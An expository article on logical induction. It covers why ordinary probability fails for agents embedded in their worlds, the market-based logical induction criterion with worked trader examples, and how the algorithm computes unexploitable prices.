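# Logical induction and agents smaller than the worlds they model

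## Why ordinary probability does not fit an agent inside its own world

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to logical and mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and for revising those probabilities as proofs come in. A typical statement is "this program outputs 7", where the program is available to read but would take years to run. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, introduced the method and proved its main properties in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treated a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, required that no quickly computable betting strategy make unlimited profits at limited risk, and gave an algorithm that meets this requirement. They describe the algorithm as impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the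 long run.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything its beliefs imply. Mathematicians hold firm opinions about conjectures long before anyone settles them, and the theory has no account of what those opinions are or how evidence should change them. "Logical Induction" (2016) opens with one such conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which then had a good deal of evidence behind it but no proof. Logical induction also matters to the theory of agents, because a person or a robot is part of the environment it acts on and has nowhere near enough time or memory to work out all the implications of its beliefs.

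### Facts and their consequences

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with one input wire and one output wire. A person can know exactly which algorithm the computer runs and still not know what it will output. The output may depend on the input, which in turn depends on a coin toss the person did not see. Or the computer may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the person has not done the calculation.

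Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because someone has to look at the coin to resolve it. The person can work out the digit by reasoning alone, since the definition of π and the text of the program already fix the answer. Not knowing the digit is therefore a case of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Most practical problems involve both kinds.

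People can easily assign probabilities to logical claims they are uncertain about. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π, which nobody can compute in a reasonable time. For a large number N that nobody has tested for divisors, it gives 1/ln N as a reasonable first estimate of the probability that N is prime, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Neither the digit nor the primality of N is random, so these probabilities describe the uncertainty of someone who has not finished working out the answer.

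### Why a coherent reasoner must know everything provable

The difficulty is that the usual rules of probability forbid those guesses. Yuan sets out the rules for sentences of a formal language such as the language of arithmetic. An assignment of probabilities P is *coherent* if it satisfies three conditions:

- a trivially true sentence has probability 1;
- equivalent sentences have the same probability;
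- P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A), for any sentences A and B.

Suppose A implies B. Then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the third condition becomes P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). Since probabilities are never negative, P(A) ≤ P(B). A reasoner can therefore never be more confident in a claim than in something the claim implies.

Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then arithmetic proves φ, since writing out the calculation is a proof. Arithmetic therefore also proves "if 1+1=2, then φ", because in formal logic an if-then statement holds whenever its second half does, even if the two halves are unrelated. By the inequality, P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ), so a coherent reasoner, who is certain that 1+1=2, must also give φ probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives φ probability 0. A coherent reasoner therefore cannot give φ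 any probability between 0 and 1, such as 1/10.

This condition is called *logical omniscience*, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. A set of axioms permits certain truth assignments, which label every sentence as true or false. According to a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, a probability assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when it can be produced by spreading weight over all the permitted truth assignments and letting P(φ) be the total weight of the ones that make φ true. A reasoner with coherent probabilities can therefore be unsure about a sentence that the axioms leave undecided, but not about a digit of π, because every permitted truth assignment gives the digits the same values.

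The classical defence of coherence also demands logical omniscience. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person with incoherent probabilities is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the person considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the other party does not. Anyone who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who prices it at 1/10. By that standard, every mathematician has been irrational. Some philosophers accept this and treat omniscience as an ideal that people fall short of, but that ideal does not help someone who has to bet before the calculation ends.

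Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the obvious fix, requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B, leaves open the important question of what the probabilities should be before then. In their example, a reasoner considers two claims about a program run on the input 7: that it outputs 0, and that it outputs 1. The reasoner could be certain of both claims until the program finished, and only then correct itself, without violating anything it had proved about the output. This would still be bad reasoning, because the claims clearly exclude each other even before the program finishes. A theory of logical uncertainty must allow uncertainty about the output but rule out certainty in both claims.

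### Agents outside and inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that these problems are central for a large class of agents. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. No clearly defined channel connects her to the rest of it. She is smaller than the environment, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

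The best formal theories of rational agents describe Alexei. They start from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of sequence prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It assigns each sequence the probability that a universal computer, running a program chosen by coin flips, produces output that begins with that sequence. A given program of n bits has probability 2^−n, so short programs carry the most weight. These probabilities form the *universal semimeasure*, which is in effect a weighted mixture of all effective predictors. (It is "semi" because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1.) Its great merit is that no predictor in the mixture can beat it by more than a fixed amount. If a predictor h has weight w, the mixture gives any evidence e a probability of at least w·h(e), so its total loss in bits exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/w). For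 example, a predictor with weight 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most ten bits, summed over all time.

Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, adds actions and rewards. It considers every program that could turn its actions into the observations and rewards received so far, weights each program by its length as before, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well. No computer can run AIXI, which Demski and Garrabrant accept in an idealisation. They object to defining intelligence by an agent much bigger than anything it has to learn about, because this leaves out the feature of Emmy's situation that most needs explaining.

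The technical complaint concerns *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the reasoner considers. Game theorists say that such a reasoner's prior has a "grain of truth". Alexei satisfies this assumption because his head holds every game. Demski and Garrabrant argue that it fails for an agent inside the environment, because an exact model of the environment would include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself and could not fit inside its head. The bound on Solomonoff's predictions holds without realizability because it compares the mixture only with its own members. Other guarantees, including every known optimality result for AIXI's actions, depend on realizability, and without it a Bayesian's beliefs may oscillate forever.

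For AIXI, the failure can be proved. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own hypothesis class. A program can approximate those environments' probabilities from below, but picking the best action under the whole mixture is harder. So when AIXI must also predict its own actions, the process generating the history is outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also concludes that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class.

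Wyeth and Hutter also tried the simplest way of embedding AIXI in its environment, which is to treat actions and observations as one long sequence and let Solomonoff's mixture predict all of it. They tested this on one of the easiest possible environments, where the reward equals the agent's last action, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the mixture gives to the true rewards falls to zero, although a person would see the pattern at once. This is a worst case, since an adversary has to choose the actions, no program can generate them, and the agent might never produce them on its own. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities sum to 1 even lets it learn every deterministic environment that it can approximate. But the embedded agent still lacks a guarantee that AIXI has when it is outside its environment, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the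 embedded agent behaves well in practice.

### A correct model that nobody can run

Realizability is about having the right hypothesis, and omniscience is about knowing what it implies. Demski and Garrabrant connect the two problems by questioning what "having the right hypothesis" means. They note that an agent much smaller than its environment might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions, yet be able to work out only a rough idea of what follows. Such an agent has no empirical uncertainty left, because it knows precisely which environment it is in, and nearly all of its uncertainty is logical.

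This interferes with learning from experience as well as mathematics. A Bayesian tests a hypothesis by checking how probable the observation was under it, and someone who can't work out that probability doesn't know how much the observation supports the hypothesis. Suppose that a sealed box displays either the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π or the word "odd" every time, and that an observer thinks the two equally likely. The box displays "odd". Under the first hypothesis, the probability of this was either 1 or 0, but the observer doesn't know which. If the observer treats it as 1/2, the probability that the box always displays "odd" rises to 2/3. Later the observer computes the digit. If it is odd, the display was certain under both hypotheses, and the probability returns to 1/2. If it is even, the probability rises to 1. The observer makes this second revision by calculation, without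 new evidence. Embedded agents constantly make revisions of this kind, which a coherent reasoner never makes.

Demski and Garrabrant also draw on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, noting that no computable probability distribution can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Every hypothesis in a computable prior over mathematics is therefore wrong. Updating such a prior on each new theorem, the natural approach, produces the same endless swings of belief that a failure of realizability can produce elsewhere.

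### Whether a part must be smaller than the whole

One commenter in a forum discussion of embedded agency raised a good objection to the claim that an agent cannot contain a complete model of itself. The commenter argued that it is a mistake to infer "smaller than the environment" from "inside the environment", and offered quines as the counterexample. A *quine* is a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from anywhere. The usual construction stores the text of a printing routine as data, and the routine prints that data twice, once as it stands and once in quotation marks. The same method lets almost any program reconstruct its own text and then use it, with little extra code.

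The commenter then generalized the point. Let the agent be a program A and the environment a program W with a slot for the agent. The slot may hold a different program A′ that behaves exactly as A does. A can then contain the full text of W-with-A′, so the part contains a description of the whole. (A′ could not contain that text word for word, since no finite text contains a longer one.) This is possible because programs with the same behaviour can differ vastly in length. On this view, embedding alone does not force realizability to fail, and one could study all the puzzles of embedded agency in environments that are finite programs.

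An agent can hold an exact description of its environment, and Demski and Garrabrant mostly concede this in their remark about the agent who knows all of physics. The natural reply is that the limit is on computing. If the agent uses that description to simulate the next hour step by step, it has to reproduce its own steps, including those of the simulation, along with all the others in the environment. The simulation takes more than an hour, because the agent does only a fraction of the work its environment does in that time. Shortcuts exist for many questions. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses without simulating the Moon's atoms. But no shortcut works for every question. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

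The reply is correct, with two qualifications. First, a short exact description exists only if the environment is regular enough to have one. If the rest of the environment stores more bits than the agent's memory, most possible arrangements of those bits have no description short enough for the agent to store. A quine lets the agent describe itself, but it doesn't help the agent describe the rest of the environment. Second, a description can be wrong even when the agent has enough memory and computing time, because the environment may react to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker charting a road still under construction, whose builders will read the map and then build the road differently to prove it wrong. The map will be false even if the mapmaker has the builders' full plans and unlimited computing time.

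### A formal sense of being limited

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea that an agent is limited by being embedded in its world. Other researchers had imposed limits by hand, by capping the agent's memory or computing time. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow from the agent's position inside its environment. Their environment is made of cells and can carry out any algorithm. Every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on finitely many neighbouring cells. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares. An agent is a finite patch of such a grid, with some cells serving as inputs, some as outputs and the rest as internal state.

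They prove that the size of the internal state space limits such an agent's capacity, so there are patterns of input and output it cannot produce. Enlarging the agent raises this limit but does not remove it. For example, an automaton with n internal states and an unchanging input must return to an earlier state within n steps, and from then on it repeats itself. The digits of π never settle into a cycle, so no such automaton, however large, can print them forever unless it uses the cells around it as extra memory.

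The theorem fits the amended reply to the quine objection. A modest patch of the Game of Life grid could store the game's rule, which takes one sentence to state, but it could not store the current state of an unbounded grid. Lewandowski and colleagues also run into the limit on computing. They propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, defined through the lengths of the shortest programs that reproduce its behaviour. Calculating this measure exactly for a finite agent takes more resources than the agent has, so the agent must estimate it. The capacity theorem is weak, since it uses little more than the fact that the agent is finite. It concerns what an agent can do, and leaves open what the agent should believe about questions it lacks the means to answer.

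### Earlier attempts

That question is older than the study of embedded agents. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, called a body of beliefs reasonable if its owner can reason from it without reaching a contradiction, and proposed to presume beliefs reasonable until shown otherwise. This allows for a person who has not yet noticed all the consequences of their beliefs, and the book has a section on degrees of belief in mathematical theorems. In 1964 Gaifman formalised coherence for sentences of logic. He also asked that a reasoner approach certainty about a universal claim as they see more and more of its instances and, in the limit, all of them. In 1967 Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability*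 (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) begins with Savage's problem. Ian Hacking weakened both coherence and the Dutch book argument to something a limited person could satisfy. Garrabrant and colleagues judge the details of his answer unsatisfactory but its spirit close to their own.

More recent work studied what a program could achieve. In 2012 Abram Demski set out the framework that the 2016 paper adopts, along with the requirement that a reasoner give some probability above zero to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues described a probability distribution over sentences that had many of the desired properties, including Gaifman's. The same year, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate that distribution, or any other set of beliefs that satisfies Gaifman's condition, is coherent in a weak sense, and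 avoids complete certainty about what nobody has proved. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore gave up Gaifman's condition.

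## The market in sentences and the rule against exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition but kept the idea behind the Dutch book, that a reasoner with bad probabilities loses money to someone who bets against those probabilities. They changed who may bet and how much the reasoner must lose before the probabilities count as bad. Their rule, the *logical induction criterion*, compares a reasoner's daily probabilities with a growing list of proved theorems.

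### Prices and theorems

Suppose that for every sentence φ of a formal language there is a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner's probability for φ is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share. A reasoner who gives φ a probability of 75% must buy or sell a share for 75 cents whenever anyone asks. A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists in which every price is a fraction between 0 and 1. "Computable" means only that some program prints the lists in order, taking any finite time over each one.

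The daily lists separate what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. Most people know that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but they have to count when there are sixteen ones. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. A reasoner who notices that such sums are even exactly when the number of ones is even can fill in many cells at once. Until then those cells hold guesses, and the criterion applies to those guesses.

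The theorems come from a *deductive process*, a computable, growing list of sentences established as true. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. On day n the list contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The list is finite on any given day, and every theorem eventually appears on it. A database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs would also work. A good reasoner should give high prices to sentences long before they appear on the list.

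### Valuing a share in an unsettled sentence

To tell whether a trader is beating the market, one has to value the trader's shares every day, including shares in unsettled sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with truth assignments. A truth assignment is plausible on day n, or *propositionally consistent* with that day's list, if it makes every sentence on the list true and obeys the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if".

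This test is lenient. No plausible assignment makes both "the digit is even" and "the digit is not even" true, but one may make both "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" true until the list contains a statement that rules this out. A plausible assignment may even make "x + 0 = x for every number x" true and "7 + 0 = 7" false, because the test treats a statement about all numbers as a single unit with no internal structure. The test doesn't apply the step from the general claim to the instance until the deductive process lists it.

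This leniency removes the need for logical omniscience. In Gaifman's theorem, coherent probabilities come from truth assignments that agree with every consequence of the axioms, and no program can check that agreement in general. But a program can check the propositional consistency of a finite collection of sentences with a truth table. As the process lists more theorems, fewer assignments remain plausible. If it lists all the theorems of PA, the assignments that are never ruled out are exactly those consistent with PA.

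### Traders

A *trader* is a rule that issues orders to buy or sell shares each day, based on the prices up to and including that day's. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices, which ensures that there are prices at which the day's orders can make at most a negligible profit. A trader may sell shares it does not own, in which case it receives the price at once and owes $1 a share if the sentence is true.

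Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that knows some arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 | −$3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 | +$0.98 |

The order costs $2.47. The portfolio is worth the same amount at market prices, so the trader has neither gained nor lost. Its value differs under different truth assignments. Suppose the deductive process has listed nothing relevant yet. The most favourable plausible assignment makes 1+1=2 true and Goldbach's conjecture false, so the trader holds $4 in shares, owes nothing, and is $1.53 ahead. The least favourable makes 1+1=2 false and the conjecture true, so the four shares are worthless and the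 trader owes $4 on the ones it sold, for a net worth of −$6.47. Once the process lists 1+1=2, the trader holds $4 and owes at most $1, so it is at least 53 cents ahead whether the conjecture is true or false. These valuations, cash included, are the trader's *plausible net worth*.

A trader can profit without understanding the sentences. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents. A trader that buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" gains one cent, because every plausible assignment gives the two sentences the same value. In the paper's version of this strategy, the size of the order equals the gap between the prices, so the order shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes.

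### Unlimited gains at limited risk

A trader *exploits* a market if the set of its plausible net worths is bounded below but not above. Let Tᵢ be the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives. For a truth assignment W, let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value under W of everything the trader has accumulated by day n. The plausible net worths are these values for every day n and every W that is plausible on day n.

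Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. Until then, some plausible assignment makes the shares worthless, so by day 9 the trader may be down $4.50. On day 10 its ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10 in every plausible assignment. From then on, the trader gains 50 cents a day from the market for ever. If the sentence had appeared on day t instead, the trader would have risked at most t/2 dollars.

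A trader can make steady profits without exploiting the market. Suppose the process never settles a sentence, and its price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. One trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It makes $2, $20 and $200, but puts $4, $40 and $400 at risk. Its plausible net worth has no lower bound, so it does not exploit the market. A trader that never holds more than one share does exploit the market, because it makes 20 cents on each swing and never risks more than 40 cents.

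A trader can exploit the market through sentences that the process never lists, so a share's value can't depend only on a $1 payout when its sentence is listed. Let φ and ψ be sentences that PA cannot prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", every plausible assignment makes at least one of them true, so the portfolio is worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase without end. The trader profits without knowing which sentence is true, because the two prices add up to 50 cents when they should add up to at least $1.

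### The criterion and its time limit

A market is a *logical inductor* over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. This condition is called the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a possible use, in which a program must judge, before it has found a proof either way, whether another program will cooperate with it.

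A trader is "efficiently computable" if a program can write out its order for day n within a number of steps given by some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. On day 100, these limits are 10,000 and five million steps, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, would allow about 10³⁰. The program may also contain any finite list of facts, since looking them up adds only a fixed number of steps.

If traders had unlimited computing time, no computable market could satisfy the criterion. For any such market, let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is below 50 cents". (Arithmetic can express sentences that refer to themselves.) A trader with enough time can run the market's own program to find the price, and so learn whether φₙ is true. If the price is below 50 cents, φₙ is true, and the trader buys a share worth $1 for less than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, and the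 trader sells a worthless share for at least 50 cents. Either way, it gains at least 50 cents. By waiting for the process to settle one sentence before trading the next, it never risks more than 50 cents. The traders must therefore have too little computing time to reproduce the market's calculations.

Polynomial time was chosen for convenience. A polynomial-time program can call another as a subroutine and still run in polynomial time, so proofs can easily build complicated traders from simple ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that the choice is not crucial to the definition. If traders had only n² steps, or time proportional to n, a market could meet the criterion with less computation, but it could miss patterns that take longer to find. With looser limits, the market would need more computation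 but would catch more of these patterns.

The logical induction criterion is a minimum standard that leaves room for much better reasoners. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a forum post, gives an example. It starts from any logical inductor over PA and a sequence of sentences φₙ about that inductor's prices. The inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. Suppose the nth such price takes f(n) steps to compute. A second market over PA, built to withstand every trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n), also withstands the ordinary polynomial-time traders, so it too is a logical inductor. But its traders have time to compute the first market's prices, so its price for φₙ approaches $1 when φₙ is true and $0 when φₙ is false.

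The post uses this pair to show that the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. The average price of φₙ approaches 75 cents when φₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false. Because this price indicates whether φₙ is true but doesn't reach $1 or 0, a quick trader can buy whenever it is near 75 cents, sell whenever it is near 25, and make about 25 cents a share.

The criterion would not become trivial if traders had no time limit. Even a trader that had every answer would not force prices to their final values in a day, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit at limited risk. The market can still lose a finite amount to such a trader while its prices catch up. However, a market that withstood every computable trader could not itself be computable, for the reason given above.

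### A weaker Dutch book

The criterion weakens the requirement that Ramsey and de Finetti placed on a rational person. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek calls arguments of their kind the most famous justification for the view that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. In the classical version, any set of bets that guarantees a loss shows that the person is irrational, no matter how small the loss is or how hard the bets are to find.

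Suppose that a market prices a true sentence about a digit at 10 cents until the deductive process lists it on day 1,000, and at $1 from then on. A trader with the answer written into its program buys one share every day. It makes 90 cents on each of the first 999 shares, or $899.10 in total, and nothing on later shares. The market fails de Finetti's standard on the first day, but it can still meet the criterion because the loss is finite. It would fail the criterion if a quick program could keep finding underpriced true sentences forever, at limited risk, without the market correcting its prices.

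Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, a commentary on the 2016 paper, explains why this tolerance is needed. The bookmaker has the easier job because it needs to find only one flaw, while the reasoner must keep all its beliefs consistent.

Philosophers had already looked for a weaker standard. Hacking proposed, in effect, that a person must treat a logical truth as certain only once they know it to be one. Plausible truth assignments have a similar role in logical induction, since they exclude only what the theorems listed so far exclude. The criterion also requires learning. The reasoner described earlier is certain, until a program finishes, both that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1. If the reasoner makes this mistake on every input, a trader can sell one share in each claim at $1 a share. The trader collects $2 and can never owe more than that, so it risks nothing. Once the process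 lists the theorem that the program cannot give both outputs, the trader owes at most $1 and has gained at least $1. Repeating this for input after input gives unlimited profit, so a logical inductor cannot keep making the mistake.

Eells came to the subject through the *problem of old evidence*. The probability of a theory T given evidence E is P(T and E)/P(E). If everyone is already certain of E, this is just P(T), and the evidence gives the theory no support. Yet astronomers had long known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's equations accounted for it, and they rightly counted it in favour of general relativity. They had learned that the theory implied the drift, which a logically omniscient reasoner would have known from the start. Eells called for weaker Dutch book conditions that would allow for such discoveries. Garrabrant and colleagues think logical inductors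 solve the problem only in a weak sense. An inductor gets better at finding patterns in old data, but their algorithm does this by running through all possible traders, which explains little about how anyone invents a theory.

A person who violates Ramsey's and de Finetti's rules is immediately irrational, but this weaker criterion applies only in the long run. If someone replaced all of a logical inductor's prices with $1 on a million different days, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could turn a finite number of bad days into unlimited profit. The criterion therefore does not guarantee a sensible price for any particular sentence on any particular day.

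The case for the criterion rests mainly on how much follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten other properties that people had wanted from a reasoner followed. Their informal argument is that if a quick program can identify a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, some trader can use the pattern to exploit the market. The argument applies even to a sensible person who would refuse to bet, because the betting is a way of finding flaws in a set of beliefs, and nobody has to collect the money. In *New paper*, its announcement of the result, MIRI suggested that the criterion may do for reasoners with limited deductive power what the ban on Dutch books does for ideal ones. That hope is reasonable, though a guarantee about the long run supports it less strongly than the classical argument supports the ban.

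### Inductors with the answers built in

The definition applies to one deductive process at a time. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter called this a mistake and argued that the definition should require success for every deductive process, because an inductor tailored to a single process may use foreknowledge instead of induction.

One fair criticism of the definition of a logical inductor is that it considers only the prices, not how the reasoner arrived at them. Consider a program that has the axioms of PA built in, ignores the theorems it receives, and prints the prices that a genuine learner would set while watching PA's theorems appear. This program is a logical inductor over PA. If it were connected to a different deductive process, it would print the same prices and could lose money without limit. The results about what logical inductors learn depend only on the definition,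 so they also hold for this program, even though it ignores the evidence.

The criticism does not apply to the paper's algorithm, which accepts any deductive process as input and satisfies the criterion for each. No one could build every answer about PA into a market, since no program can decide which sentences PA proves. But for some simpler processes, every answer can be built in. For example, if a process announces one binary digit of π each day, a market with a built-in program for π prices every digit correctly from the start, at $1 or $0, and no trader can take any money from it.

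Oddly, this market fails the 2016 definition. Each day n, a trader orders shares in the claim that the next day's digit is a 1, taking n shares if they are free and none if they cost $1. It therefore buys shares only when the claim is false. But until the process reveals the digit, some plausible assignment makes the claim true and the shares worth n dollars. The next day they are worthless. Since π has infinitely many zeros in binary, this keeps happening with ever larger n. The trader's plausible net worth is never negative and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market even though it never receives any money. For a similar reason, the final prices that a logical inductor approaches would fail the criterion if a market quoted them from the first day, which another reader found troubling.

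The commenter described a weaker criterion, from unpublished work, under which traders must actually make the money. The market with π built in meets that criterion. The commenter also recalled a theorem that the two criteria agree if a method has to succeed for every deductive process, perhaps with some further technical conditions. If so, whether to count money that traders never actually make matters much less than whether the method works for every process. An agent learning about its environment needs a method that works for every process. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the listed sentences could report a webcam's pixels as easily as theorems, and nobody can build in beforehand what a camera will record.

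## How to compute prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a method exists by constructing one. Their algorithm merges the infinitely many efficiently computable traders into one, then looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. The price-setting is easiest to follow with one trader and one logical sentence.

### One trader and one sentence

On day n, a trader's program writes a formula, rather than a fixed order, for each sentence it wants to trade. The formula gives the number of shares in terms of the prices up to and including day n. It may contain prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. All these operations are continuous, so the number of shares varies continuously with the prices. The market can use the formula to compute the trader's order at any prices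 before setting them.

Let D(p) be the number of shares the trader orders at price p, negative for a sale. If D(p) is zero at some price, the market quotes that price. If D(p) is positive at every price, the market quotes $1, and the trader pays the most its shares could be worth. If D(p) is negative at every price, the market quotes $0, and the trader gives its shares away. These are the only cases, because D is continuous and cannot change sign without passing through zero. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer used this rule in *Defensive Forecasting* (2018, first released in 2005) to forecast sequences of zeros and ones. They proved that a gambler whose bets vary continuously with the forecast never makes money, even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

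The rule fails for a trader that buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price. Whatever price the market quotes, this trader gains at least 50 cents under one of the two truth values. With most sentences it may lose, but it always wins with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A continuous trader can closely imitate this one by buying a share at 49.9 cents and selling one at 50.1, but at some price in between it orders nothing, and the market quotes that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices. Vovk and colleagues note that if bets can jump as the forecast changes, the forecaster appears to need random forecasts.

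A price that defeats one trader can still be a poor forecast. Vovk and colleagues consider a gambler who tests whether the forecasts are too low on average by betting on a 1 every time. The forecaster defeats this gambler by always forecasting 1. If the gambler tests for errors in both directions, the forecaster can choose 0 or 1 each time to cancel its accumulated error, but these forecasts are also uninformative. The forecasts became sensible when the bets depended on the forecast itself, through many small tests that each covered only forecasts near one value. On 1,000 random bits, the resulting forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 from how often it has come up so far. A logical inductor has to withstand so many traders because the quality of its prices depends on which traders they withstand.

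### Many sentences at once

A trader's order for one sentence may depend on the price of another, so the market has to set all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a price list for k sentences as a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. They define a map that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at the current prices, which works even though adding shares to dollars has no financial meaning. The map then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0.

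Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point, adding the trader's order for a sentence to its price and limiting the result to between $0 and $1 gives the same price again. So for each sentence, the trader either orders nothing, buys at $1, or sells at $0. The trader cannot profit in any of these cases, whichever sentences are true.

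The trader from the previous section that compares φ with "not not φ" illustrates the map. If φ costs p and "not not φ" costs q, the trader buys q − p shares of φ and p − q shares of "not not φ". The map sends p to p + (q − p) = q, and q to q + (p − q) = p. It swaps the two prices, so its fixed points are exactly those price lists on which the two are equal. There are infinitely many of these, and the trader buys nothing at any of them. Applying the map repeatedly would not find a fixed point if the prices started at 40 and 50 cents, because they would keep swapping.

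The algorithm searches for approximate prices because the exact prices may not be fractions. For example, a trader that orders ½ − p² shares of a sentence priced at p orders nothing only when p is the square root of ½, about 0.7071, which is irrational. On day n, the algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds prices at which the day's order gains at most 2^−n dollars under every truth assignment. Such a list exists near the exact prices, because the largest possible gain is at most zero there and varies continuously with the prices. Each check is finite because an order for k sentences has at most 2^k different outcomes.

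If the algorithm tries fractions in order of their denominators, the prices it quotes to the trader above are 1/2 on day 3, 2/3 on day 4 and 12/17 on day 10. The last is about a tenth of a cent from the exact value. The daily allowances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1 over any number of days, so a single known trader never gains as much as $1 in total and cannot exploit the market over any deductive process.

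### Limiting each trader's losses

Setting prices against the sum of all traders' orders could leave the market open to exploitation, because a reckless trader's losses can offset a successful trader's gains. If one trader gains $1 a day forever and another loses $2 a day, together they lose $1 a day. Prices that limit only the traders' combined gains would not stop the first trader from exploiting the market.

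Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a procedure called Budgeter, which takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and produces a restricted copy of the trader. The copy submits the trader's orders as long as they could not bring the trader's total losses above b dollars under any plausible truth assignment. When an order could do so, the copy shrinks it just enough to keep its own losses within the budget, then stops trading permanently. Suppose a new trader with a $1 budget orders two shares at 80 cents each. It could lose $1.60, so the copy buys 1.25 shares for $1 and never trades again, even if the shares later pay out.

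Shrinking the order keeps it continuous, while cancelling it can leave the market without a workable price. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, restate the algorithm with a simpler rule that cancels any order the trader might be unable to afford, and regard the change as harmless. But suppose a buyer with $1 wants two shares at any price, and a seller with ample funds offers one share at any price. Under the cancelling rule, the buyer takes two shares at 50 cents or less and none above that, so the pair's combined order jumps from buying one share to selling one. Under the shrinking rule, the buyer takes 1/p shares at any price p above 50 cents, and the two orders balance at $1.

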